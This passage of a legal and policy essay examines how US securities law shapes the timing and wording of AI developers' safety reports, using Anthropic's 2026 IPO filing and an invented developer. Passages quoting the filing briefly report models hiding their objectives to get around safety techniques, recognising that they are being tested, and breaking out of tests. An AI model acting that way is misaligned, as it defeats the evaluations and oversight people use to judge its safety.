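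Section 12(a)(2) applies to the prospectus, which is the part of the registration statement that goes to investors, and to what sellers tell investors during the offering. A seller is not liable for an error if it proves that it did not know of the error and could not have found it with reasonable care. Under the SEC's Rule 159, only the information that investors had when they committed to buy counts, so a later correction in the final prospectus does not.

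| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 | Section 12(a)(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Intent or recklessness | Irrelevant for the company | Seller must prove reasonable care |
| Silence about a fact that SEC rules require | Not enough by itself under 10b-5(b) | Enough | Not enough by itself |
| Date that counts | When the company speaks | When the registration takes effect | When the investor commits to buy |
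| Who can sue | People who bought or sold the securities | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering | People who bought from the seller in the offering |

*Macquarie* therefore does little to protect a company during an offering. Form S-1 requires the same discussion of risks and known trends as an annual report. If a likely release delay belongs in that discussion and the company leaves it out, investors can sue over the omission alone.

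A forecast such as "We expect to release our next model in the spring" is also riskier in an IPO prospectus than on an earnings call a year later. Since 1995 a statutory safe harbour has protected many forecasts by listed companies, provided they come with meaningful warnings, but Congress excluded initial public offerings. A company going public has to rely on *Omnicare* for its opinions, and on an older judge-made rule that specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading.

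Section 11 measures damages from no higher than the offering price, which was $83 for Anthropic. If disclosure of a hidden test result cut the share price from the opening $111.50 to $95, investors who had bought at the opening would lose 15% and recover nothing under Section 11, because $95 is still above the offering price. Buyers must also show that their shares came from the registered offering, as the Supreme Court held in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). Anthropic's staff could sell some of their own shares on the first day, so people who bought on Nasdaq may struggle to prove that their shares came from the offering.

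### A result that arrives before pricing

A registration statement normally takes effect 20 days after filing. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes a standard clause that delays the effective date until the company asks for the statement to take effect or the SEC sets a date. Such a clause gives a developer time to react to a new test result.

Suppose the invented developer is still private, has publicly filed for an IPO, and plans to sell 5% of the company for $20 billion on day 10. The uplift trial ends on day 0, with the same expected loss as before, 1.25% of the company's value. The threshold decision is due on day 12, two days after pricing. The company can amend the prospectus, postpone the sale, or decide that the result is immaterial.

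Deciding that the result is immaterial is quickest, but the company bears the whole risk of being wrong. Careful notes of its reasoning would help its directors and banks prove that they investigated, but would not help the company itself.

In an amendment, the company could disclose that recent safety tests had made it more likely to postpone a major release, and explain how a postponement would affect revenue. It might not need to give the scores. But investors have to receive the new information before they commit, so the banks may have to send out a revised prospectus and let them reconsider their orders.

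Postponing the sale until after day 12 would let the company report a decision instead of a probability. But markets could fall in the meantime, or investors who expected a sale on day 10 could guess that something has gone wrong. A delay of a few days seems worth the risk here because the decision will come so soon, but a developer with a dozen trials under way cannot wait for all of them.

Some arithmetic shows how Section 11 affects the temptation to say nothing. If the company hides the result, it sells its shares for 1.25% too much and gains $250 million. If the model is then delayed, the shares lose 1.25% and the new investors lose $250 million. If the government forces a withdrawal, the shares lose 15% and the investors lose $3 billion. With full compensation, the company's expected bill is:

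0.40 × $250 million + 0.05 × $3 billion = $100 million + $150 million = $250 million

In theory, the damages a company expects to pay for withholding a test result exactly cancel what it gains by withholding it. In practice, silence becomes more attractive because some investors never sue, others settle cheaply, and a jump in the share price after listing can eliminate the damages. Legal costs and directors' personal liability make it less attractive.

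The underwriters usually hold a final call with management just before pricing to check that nothing important has changed. If nobody on that call has spoken to the evaluation team, the underwriters will find it harder to prove that they investigated reasonably.

A result that arrives after pricing creates less liability under the 1933 Act, but the offering is not yet complete. For 25 days after a company lists, dealers who sell its shares generally have to make a current prospectus available, which for Anthropic means until about 13 December. Anthropic also gave its underwriters 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares, and a serious result during that time could require a supplement to the prospectus.

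### What a developer may publish while it is selling shares

The Securities Act also restricts true statements. Before a company files publicly, it may not offer its shares except in some private meetings with large institutions. A confidential draft does not count as a public filing. Between the public filing and the date the registration takes effect, the company may make oral offers, but written offers must be in a prospectus or another document that meets SEC conditions. It may not complete any sales until that date.

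Breaking these rules is called gun-jumping. Buyers then have a year to demand their money back, even if nothing the company published was false. Anthropic's offering raised about $81 billion, so the refunds could be very large.

The term "offer" has a very broad meaning. The SEC has long held that publicity can be an offer if it stirs up interest in a company's shares, even if it never mentions the shares. Anthropic announced its confidential draft in June under Rule 135, which allows a short notice with a few basic facts. But a developer that keeps releasing models cannot limit itself to such notices for half a year.

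Rule 169 protects ordinary business communications by a company that does not yet report to the SEC. It covers factual information about the business and its products if the company has regularly released the same kind of information before, in much the same way. The information must be meant for people such as customers and suppliers, not for investors. Rule 168, for companies that already file reports, also covers forecasts and information meant for investors. Neither rule covers information about the offering itself.

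| Publication | Rule 169 (not yet reporting) | Rule 168 (already reporting) |
|---|---|---|
| System card with test scores, like those for earlier models | Probably protected | Probably protected |
| Forecast of when a future model will cross a threshold | Not protected | Probably protected if the company regularly publishes such forecasts |
| Chief executive's essay on the future of AI | Mostly not protected | Doubtful |
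| System card sent to fund managers to promote the offering | Not protected | Not protected |

A publication outside these rules is not automatically an offer. The SEC would still have to show that it was likely to interest people in the shares, and a warning about human extinction seems unlikely to do that. But a forecast that AI will soon speed up a developer's own research describes both a danger and a reason to expect growth. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that this kind of self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan. If a risk report predicts it, a suspicious regulator could therefore see the report as an offer.

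The cautious solution is to put the information in the prospectus. Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company went public in 2004, so Google printed the whole interview in an amended prospectus. That dealt with the publicity problem, but it also made every claim in the interview subject to Section 11.

SpaceX was much less cautious. After it filed its prospectus, Elon Musk posted details of its contract with Anthropic, including some missing from the prospectus, which SpaceX later added. The Information reported that Musk also gave a livestreamed interview to a bank's wealthy clients about a week before the listing, and that the SEC had signalled it would not restrain the company. SpaceX's bylaws restrict shareholder lawsuits and send some disputes to arbitration, which may also weaken the threat of private claims. OpenAI's lawyers may conclude that the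 publicity rules are looser than they used to be, but a later SEC could enforce them more strictly.

### Anthropic's registration statement

No item in Form S-1 calls for capability test results. Jia's *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?* describes a December 2025 recommendation by an SEC advisory committee that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it and report its material effects. Even that recommendation would not have required test scores. How much Anthropic wrote about dangerous capabilities therefore depended on its lawyers' view of what was material and on how the company wanted to present itself.

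Risk disclosure took up nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A September draft had about 80 pages of risk factors in a main body of 261 pages, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). SpaceX's prospectus had about 38 pages of risk factors in 277.

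That comparison does not prove Anthropic was franker about its models, because AI is only one part of SpaceX's business. The tone of the two documents is a better guide. SpaceX estimated the market it could serve at $28.5 trillion and called it the largest in human history. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told The Information that he could think of no other prospectus with such grandiose statements.

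*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern that Anthropic said existed even "within our organization". Models might act harmfully on their own and at scale. They write much of Anthropic's code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research or weaken the training of its successors. Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

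Anthropic also disclosed limits of its tests. In the September draft, it said that models' awareness of being tested significantly limited how well their safety could be judged, and that it might not discover some unexpected abilities until a released model had caused a serious incident. In the October filing, it said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

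Under the Ninth Circuit's rule about warnings that have already come true, Anthropic could not safely describe the break-ins by its models, or the doubts about its own risk assessment that it had reported in August, as mere possibilities. Its public safety reports would help its defence, because investors could already read about the problems. But it is better for a company to disclose the facts in the prospectus than to argue later that investors should have found them elsewhere.

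In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Ten days later, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. In its draft prospectus, the company told investors that new models drove its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was inherent to staying at the frontier. The essay and the prospectus are consistent if Anthropic will slow down only when its rivals do, which is how Mowshowitz reads the filing. An investor who had read only the essay might have expected more release delays.

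### Frank or played down?

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He points out that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as routine. He also thinks Anthropic understated its willingness to bear real costs for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

Most press coverage took the opposite view. Reuters called the extinction warning extraordinary and said few companies, if any, had issued one like it. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) credits Anthropic with describing the risks to shareholders with "unusual zeal". He objects that the filing treats harm to other people only as a possible cost to Anthropic. It mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He wants the company to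 publish a separate statement about risks to the public.

Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on the draft. In the filing, it described safe AI as a collective responsibility and said it believed that "the market will reward it".

Both readings are reasonable, because Anthropic's prospectus was exceptionally blunt compared with other prospectuses but vague compared with what its own researchers publish. The company's August rating of misalignment risk as "low" was at least a judgement that an outsider could dispute. The passages on catastrophe that Nolan quotes sound more alarming but contain no estimate of likelihood.

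A long list of risks is weak evidence of candour. Ritter told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, and an extra warning is easy to add and may defeat a lawsuit. But Anthropic also warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

### A threshold met between filing and pricing

Mowshowitz and Chakravorti wrote about the version of 26 October. Over the next two weeks Anthropic changed its position on one of its capability thresholds, which makes its offering the closest real example of a result arriving before pricing. The threshold concerns AI doubling the pace of capability progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the earlier rate.

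| Date in 2026 | Event | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Registration statement | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had missed an acceleration before |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met it, though the assessment was uncertain |
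| 10 November | Second amendment; investor meetings begin | Anthropic had met it, based on expectations for future models |
| 18 November | Registration takes effect; shares priced | |

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) covered the first amendment, which mainly updated the accounts. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, compared all three versions and found no separate announcement of the new decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anyone who followed only the company's safety publications could have missed the decision.

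The change on 2 November corrected the kind of warning that caused trouble for Alphabet and Facebook. Anthropic had said that it might fail to notice an acceleration in time, and the change added that this had already happened. Section 11 liability depends only on the version that takes effect, so an error in an earlier draft creates no liability under that section if the company corrects it before then.

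The decision announced on 10 November is harder to assess. It does not contradict the system card published the day before, because the card was about one model and the decision was about the overall pace of research. But the decision rests on forecasts, which the statutory safe harbour does not protect in an IPO. *Omnicare* would apply instead, and Anthropic helped its position by explaining that it relied on expectations, not observations of current models. According to Zinner, Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

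METR saw more of the evidence than investors did. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

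METR's reports came out during the offering, and Anthropic had supplied the data and redacted some details. A company can be legally responsible for an outsider's statement if the company was closely involved in preparing it. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and thought that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration, so a court would probably treat METR's reports as independent. The redactions covered forecasts for future models, which Anthropic said could help its competitors. Investors therefore learned that Anthropic expected to double its pace, but not the numbers behind that expectation.

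By amending on the 10th, Anthropic gave investors eight days to consider the news before pricing. That day, it planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). It ended up selling 980 million at $83, including a small number from existing shareholders. The threshold evidently did not scare buyers away, and some may have seen faster research as a reason to pay more. But many other things affected demand in those eight days, so the price does not show how much the threshold mattered to buyers.

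### Warnings from Anthropic's staff

In early September, while Anthropic was still preparing its public filing, one of its researchers quit and warned that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives". Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the lawyers would turn this into a risk factor. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade above 10%. Amodei has estimated the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

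A prospectus that says only that AI "could" pose existential risks gives investors less than this, but that alone probably does not make it misleading. The word "could" is compatible with estimates of 10% or 25%, Anthropic admitted that people inside the company were worried, and investors could read the estimates in the press. One can also reasonably argue against putting a single number in a legal document. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do.

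Amodei's estimate is the most awkward for Anthropic because chief executives must sign the registration statement. If the company had called the risk of catastrophe remote, shareholders could have cited his 10–25% estimate to argue that he did not believe it. Anthropic avoided that contradiction by giving no probability, but this also left investors without the clearest indication of his view.

A staff warning would matter much more if it rested on an unpublished test than if it were a personal forecast about AI in general, as Hubinger's estimate was. If a researcher quit because a particular model had crossed a threshold, and the prospectus implied that none had, the test result would make the prospectus misleading even if the researcher never spoke about it. Underwriters who see such a resignation during an offering should ask what the researcher knew. If they ignore it, they will have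 trouble proving later that their investigation was reasonable.

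## How legal risk could change the timing, wording and honesty of safety reports

Anthropic gave investors no probability of catastrophe in its prospectus, so nobody can claim that the prospectus contradicts its chief executive's estimate. That caution does limited harm if readers can find franker statements elsewhere, such as in system cards and risk reports. But lawyers can apply the same caution to those documents, which governments, customers and researchers rely on to judge how dangerous a model is.

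### The argument that liability distorts reporting

The argument has four premises:

1. A dangerous capability result can move share prices.
2. A company can be liable for what it says about the result, if the statement is false or leaves out too much.
3. A company that says nothing is often not liable.
4. The people who approve safety reports want to avoid liability.

If all four are true, a cautious company will say less, say it later and choose vaguer words.

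The third premise is the weakest. A large developer can break the law by staying silent if it is trading in its own shares, if an earlier statement has become misleading or, under California's SB 53, if it releases a new frontier model. So the argument is stronger for vagueness than for complete silence. Courts dismiss claims over words such as "robust" but allow claims over specific facts, so a company can publish a vaguely worded report and still avoid most of the risk.

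The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that fear of liability outweighs the reasons to speak clearly. Corporate customers want to know what a model can do, governments may restrict a developer they distrust, and researchers may leave a company that hides results. But a lawyer who approves a blunt sentence may be blamed for a lawsuit and will rarely get credit for a clear report.

### Publishing late, or too soon

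Some of the best evidence on timing comes from cyberattacks. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne summarize their research on attacks against listed companies between 2010 and 2015. They compared attacks that companies disclosed immediately with attacks that companies kept quiet about until an outsider discovered them.

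| | Average fall in share value over three days | Over a month |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed the attack | 0.3% | 0.72% |
| Outsider discovered the attack | 1.5% | 3.56% |

Companies had apparently disclosed the mild attacks and hidden the serious ones. Part of the larger fall could be a penalty for the concealment. But the researchers found the same pattern when they measured severity by the companies' own damage estimates, and by the type and number of records stolen. They estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors see about a 40% chance that one has happened.

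A company's incentive to disclose bad news depends on how strongly investors suspect it is hiding some. Suppose investors see a 40% chance that a silent company is hiding an event that would cut its value by 5%. They will pay about 2% less for its shares. A company with an event that would cut its value by only 1% does better by disclosing it, because its shares then fall by 1% instead of 2%, while a company with the 5% event does better by staying silent. If investors were certain that the silent company was hiding the 5% event, it would gain nothing from silence.

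The comparison with capability tests is fairly close, because in both cases a small technical team learns something that outsiders may never find out. But an attack is almost always bad news, while a capability result can also reveal a commercial lead, which a company would want to announce early. The research covers only hidden attacks that somebody eventually discovered.

A developer could also hold a result until its next earnings date, when its lawyers are reviewing its statements anyway. A wait of several weeks makes little difference to a long-term shareholder, but it matters more to a government deciding whether to restrict a model or to a software company whose product has an unfixed flaw.

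Insider trading rules can also encourage early publication, because neither staff nor the company may trade on a material result until it is public. If the invented developer had planned a share buyback for day 5, it might publish a summary on day 3, before anyone had checked whether the group without the model had used the right tools. A rushed report can also exaggerate a danger. If OpenAI had published Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench immediately, readers would not have known how much of it came from answers in the training data.

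Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading before companies disclosed cyberattacks they had withheld. Managers were less likely to trade this way when state law clearly required them to report the attack than when they could choose whether to disclose it. A clear duty to publish may therefore reduce insider trading as well as delay.

### Choosing words that nobody can check

A system card could describe the invented trial in several ways, all of them true.

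| Wording | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| "12 of 20 novices succeeded with the model, and 5 of 20 without it" | The size of the effect and how uncertain it is |
| "The model gave novices meaningful help in one trial" | Little, unless the card defines "meaningful" |
| "We cannot rule out that the model could help some novices" | Almost nothing |
| "People could misuse advanced AI to cause serious harm" | Nothing about this model |

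"Cannot rule out" has a legitimate scientific use, because a test can show that a model has an ability but can rarely prove that it lacks one. OpenAI used the phrase about Astra in August and backed it with a costly pause. The phrase becomes evasive when a company uses it despite having a clear result, or doesn't explain what evidence would settle the question.

In their legal advice to companies, Pao and colleagues recommend plain, nontechnical language in public statements. Plain language usually helps readers, but this advice steers companies away from terms with an agreed meaning, which outsiders need to compare models. Pao and colleagues also recommend that compliance, securities and communications staff jointly review every statement about AI. This would catch contradictions, but it would also give more people a chance to delete sentences that are awkward for the company.

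Companies seem to become less precise in their disclosures after a lawsuit. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008) studied companies in 827 shareholder class actions over disclosure, filed between 1996 and 2005. After being sued, companies were less likely to hold an earnings call or issue a forecast. Their forecasts covered shorter periods, included numbers less often and gave wider ranges. The forecasts were no less accurate than before, so managers had not become worse at predicting.

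Lowry (2009), in *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, accepted that disclosure fell but was less sure what to conclude from it. Shareholders usually sue after something has gone wrong, and a company in trouble may have other reasons to say less. Earnings forecasts also differ from safety reports because they are voluntary, while SB 53 requires some account of a released model's risks. The finding about precision is the most relevant to AI developers, because a company can meet a duty to publish and still describe a result in words instead of giving the number.

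### Fewer tests and fewer written conclusions

A company can avoid disclosing a bad result by never obtaining one. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it less rigorously. They are writing about AI safety law, but securities law creates a similar incentive because shareholders have to prove what executives knew. Not knowing does not fully protect a company, however, because under *Omnicare* it cannot safely call a risk low if it never looked into it.

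Narrowing a test is harder to detect than skipping it. Suppose the invented developer had recruited 10 people per group instead of 20, and 6 had succeeded with the model and 3 without it. The success rates, 60% and 30%, are close to those in the larger trial. But by Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time even if the model made no difference. The developer could truthfully write that it had found no statistically significant uplift.

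A company could also have its lawyers arrange the test. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared for expected litigation. If a law firm hires the technical experts, the company may be able to keep their findings from people who sue it.

In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) examined how this practice affects investigations of cyberattacks. Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others in the field. All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

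Lawyers also kept recommendations out of reports. One explained that a client who received nine recommendations and followed only three could look negligent after the next attack. Written reports were less common when the victim had weak defences, so companies kept the poorest records of the incidents they could have learned most from.

Several lawyers stopped asking for written reports on data breaches after a court refused in 2020 to treat one about the bank Capital One as privileged, so weaker legal protection did not make companies more open. One lawyer estimated that about three-quarters of cases had produced a written report before the ruling, and no more than a quarter did afterwards.

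Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot show how common a practice is or prove what caused it. They did not interview companies' in-house general counsel, who might have described the trade-offs differently. They sent their findings to the participants, who suggested only minor changes.

How well these findings apply to AI depends on what the developer is investigating. They apply directly when a model breaks out of a test and hacks another company, because the developer is then conducting a breach investigation. A routine capability test is more like a security check before any attack, and courts have usually refused to treat those checks as privileged. The health insurer Premera Blue Cross could not withhold its earlier technology audits because they were a normal part of its business, even after it put lawyers in charge of them. An uplift trial required by a company's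 safety policy looks like normal business too. The developer would have a better claim to privilege for a lawyer's memo on whether to mention the result in a quarterly report.

The interviews suggest milder effects on security checks done before an attack. Some lawyers toned down alarming language, complaining that security firms exaggerated problems to win more work, and one told the investigators to leave a very bad report in draft. Most interviewees doubted that companies would avoid checks in practice, because the benefit of preventing an attack far outweighed the legal risk. That reasoning applies less well to AI developers, since much of the harm from a missed capability would fall on other people.

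Relying on privilege could also discourage outside testing, because a company that shows a privileged document to an outsider can lose that privilege. Congress dealt with this problem for some cyberattacks in a 2022 law. Operators of critical infrastructure must report certain incidents to the federal government, but reporting them does not waive privilege.

### The case that liability makes reports more honest

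Shareholders often sue companies for hiding bad news, so an early warning can be a good defence. The American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019) describes a study of this effect by Joel Houston and three co-authors. Lawsuits and disclosure affect each other, which makes the effect hard to measure, so the researchers used a court ruling that changed the risk of being sued for some companies and not others.

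In 1999 the Ninth Circuit unexpectedly made it harder for shareholders to bring fraud claims. Class actions then fell 50% more there than in other circuits. Researchers compared 467 companies in the Ninth Circuit's states with 467 similar companies elsewhere, over the four years before and after the ruling. Before the ruling, the two groups issued earnings forecasts about equally often. Three years after it, the Ninth Circuit companies averaged 2.5 forecasts a year and the others averaged 3.5.

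The effect reversed after a 2007 Supreme Court decision made the standard more uniform across the country. The researchers found a similar fall in forecasts after Nevada reduced litigation risk in 2001, and a separate study found another after a 2010 Supreme Court ruling ended US lawsuits over shares bought on foreign exchanges. These episodes are good evidence that the threat of a lawsuit can make companies disclose more.

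Other evidence suggests the opposite. When some US states made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf, companies issued more forecasts and more voluntary Form 8-K filings. The type of lawsuit may explain the difference. Rogers and Van Buskirk's results are easier to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit evidence because they studied companies that shareholders had sued. The threat of a lawsuit could encourage most companies to warn investors early, even though companies disclose less after being sued.

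The Ninth Circuit evidence concerns earnings, which investors will see within months whatever the company does. Evaluation results for a model about to launch are similar, because users and outside testers will soon discover what it can do. Results for a shelved model are more like a hidden cyberattack, since they may never become public. Liability is therefore more likely to encourage honesty about released models than about unreleased ones. In the cyberattack data, however, companies that disclosed attacks faced a higher risk of lawsuits than companies that hid them, although the measure of that risk was rough and based on whether a company was in a high-tech industry.

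Companies can also face legal claims for false reassurance, as Cruise did over its account of the accident. In each quarterly report, a listed company's chief executive and finance chief must certify that the company has procedures to bring important information to them. In 2021 the insurer First American paid about $488,000 to settle SEC charges that its procedures had failed. Its executives had made public statements about a security flaw without knowing that their staff had found it months earlier. An AI developer would make the same mistake if its evaluation team had no way to reach the people who write its public statements.

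Auditors and underwriters add checks, but few know how to judge an uplift trial. An auditor might ask whether a delayed launch affects revenue, but probably not whether the testers tried hard enough to elicit the model's capabilities.

In September, Primack (2026) suggested in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* that Anthropic might argue that the transparency required of a public company improves safety. The risk disclosures described in Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* partly support that argument, since a private company would not have had to publish them.

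Whistleblower rules protect staff who think a report is dishonest. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 bars anyone, including a private company, from impeding a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's staff agreements broke this rule. The SEC can also reward people whose information leads to large penalties. But a researcher who thinks a lawful report is too vague may have no securities violation to report.

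SB 53 covers some of these cases. It protects California-based staff who assess or manage risk if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. According to Kodama and Chen, they may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Other California employees are protected if they report a suspected breach of the law, including false statements about catastrophic risk. Neither protection covers staff who go to a journalist.

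The EU code's protection is broader in one respect. Signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks they learned about through work for the company, which seems to cover contractors as well as employees.

### Has securities law changed an AI safety report?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of securities law delaying, softening or suppressing an AI safety report. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because lawyers would make such changes in confidential drafts, and two of the most important developers are still private or were until recently.

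The clearest visible effect of an offering was more disclosure. Anthropic revealed in its amended registration statement that it had met its threshold for faster AI progress.

Commercial motives are much better documented than legal ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached dangerous capabilities. Some made such a pause depend on what competitors did. Anthropic and OpenAI were private at the time, while Meta and Google DeepMind's parent were listed, so being listed cannot explain the change. The index's grades for information sharing do not follow that division either. Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Meta a D+. The grades cover much more than test results, and four companies are too few for a firm conclusion.

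*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes how revenue pressure could affect the decisions behind a safety report. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether its risk assessments are adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report if its case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks from other companies' AI. Sharma wants investors to ask how these people would settle a disagreement, and whether the arrangement would last if Anthropic missed a revenue target.

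A rough calculation suggests that the commercial motive for softening a safety report is usually stronger than the legal one. If a blunt report raised the chance of a settlement like Alphabet's $350 million one over Google+ by two percentage points, it would add $7 million in expected settlement costs. If it also raised the chance of a launch delay costing $5 billion by two points, it would add $100 million in expected delay costs, about 14 times as much. The percentages are invented, but a company with this much revenue at stake would have a reason to soften its report even if shareholders could not sue.

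Companies also have political reasons to choose their words carefully. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its position on safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". A developer with that worry might soften a warning about its models even if it weren't concerned about shareholder lawsuits.

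In early September, OpenAI sounded more cautious about Astra than Anthropic did about its own updated models. Axios attributed both companies' changing tone to the need to convince investors and reassure regulators at the same time. Wanting to attract investors is a commercial motive, distinct from fear of being sued by them. Both companies were preparing to go public under the same securities laws, so those laws do not explain the difference in their caution.

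### Possible remedies

Fixed publication dates would make it harder to hold back a result. If investors know when a report is due, a missing result makes them suspicious, and the cyberattack evidence suggests that companies disclose more when investors are already suspicious. But a company could schedule a worrying trial to end just after the cut-off. To limit this, each report should list the trials still in progress.

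**Periodic reports not tied to a release** would cover models that a company uses internally or shelves. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers report benchmark scores for such models at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. The public would get summaries, and regulators and trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details. Arnold and Llerena add that periodic reports reduce the pressure to rush an assessment before a launch.

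Charnock and colleagues would let companies give some information to auditors and regulators first and publish it after a short delay. If the developer is listed, these recipients may have inside information during the delay, so they should promise not to trade. Charnock and colleagues concede that their proposal also cannot remove a company's fear that regulators will object to what they read.

**Minimum testing duties** would stop a company from avoiding bad news by testing less. A rule could specify which dangers to test for, how many people an uplift trial needs and how much effort testers must put into elicitation. But tests go out of date quickly. Charnock and colleagues note that the best models may be close to the maximum score on the benchmarks they recommend. A regulator would therefore need the power to update the required tests without waiting for a new law.

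**Giving outside evaluators a right to publish** would make vague wording less useful to a developer, because readers could compare the developer's summary with the evaluator's. The developer could remove dangerous details and trade secrets but could not veto the conclusions. Evaluators also need time, and the EU code recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access before a release. An evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract may still soften its wording, so the right to publish is most useful when the evaluator, like METR, takes no payment for its evaluations.

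A safe harbour for good-faith safety statements would reduce the legal risk of being specific. Congress set a precedent in 1998, when it limited liability for good-faith statements about whether computers were ready for the year 2000. In securities claims, that protection did not cover statements in SEC filings or statements that accompanied an offer of securities. An AI version could bar shareholders from claiming damages over a test result that a company published in good faith along with the test methods. The SEC could still sue over deliberate lies.

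Companies in the Ninth Circuit disclosed less once lawsuits became harder to bring, and a safe harbour could have the same effect. It should therefore protect only companies that publish their actual numbers. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a similar bargain for cyberattacks, in which investigations would be confidential whether or not a lawyer led them, and companies would in return have to disclose specific forensic evidence.

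### The invented company under a reporting scheme

Suppose the invented developer commits to publish a safety report every 90 days, covering every major trial on released and unreleased models. It also promises to announce any threshold decision within four business days and lets an outside evaluator publish its own conclusions alongside the report. The next report is due on day 40. The table compares this scheme with what a cautious company might do today.

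| Day | Cautious company today | Company under the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The trial ends | The trial ends; the evaluation team has been under a trading ban since it began |
| 12 | The committee decides that the model has crossed the biology threshold and postpones the launch | The same |
| 15 | "Our models undergo rigorous testing" | "No comment" |
| 18 | No statement | Announces the threshold decision and the postponement |
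| 30 | Says that the launch needs "further safety work" | No new statement |
| 40 | No statement | Publishes the 12 and 5 successes, the range of uncertainty and the evaluator's conclusions |
| 45 | Quarterly report says that safety work may reduce revenue | Quarterly report says the same and refers to the published result |

Under the scheme, all investors learn of the postponement by day 18. If they agree with the earlier estimate of a $7.5 billion expected loss, the shares fall by roughly 1.9%, or by less if investors had already anticipated some of the loss. The evaluation team's trading ban can end on about day 42, once investors have had time to read the report, unless another trial is under way.

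The difference is biggest if the company shelves the model. The cautious company might then never publish the result, while the scheme would still require a report on day 40. The scheme would also require the company to report a reassuring result, such as 6 successes with the model and 5 without it, so investors could infer nothing from its silence before day 40.

The developer could adopt most of this now by putting it in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and only the safe harbour would require Congress to act. Kodama and Chen explain that commitments in a large developer's framework are legally binding.

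Managers might ask the committee to delay its threshold decision, because that decision starts the four-day clock. To limit the delay, the scheme could require a decision within 14 days of a trial's end. The committee could still decide that 12 successes out of 20 fell short of "meaningful" help, but outsiders would see the numbers on day 40 and could argue that the committee was wrong.
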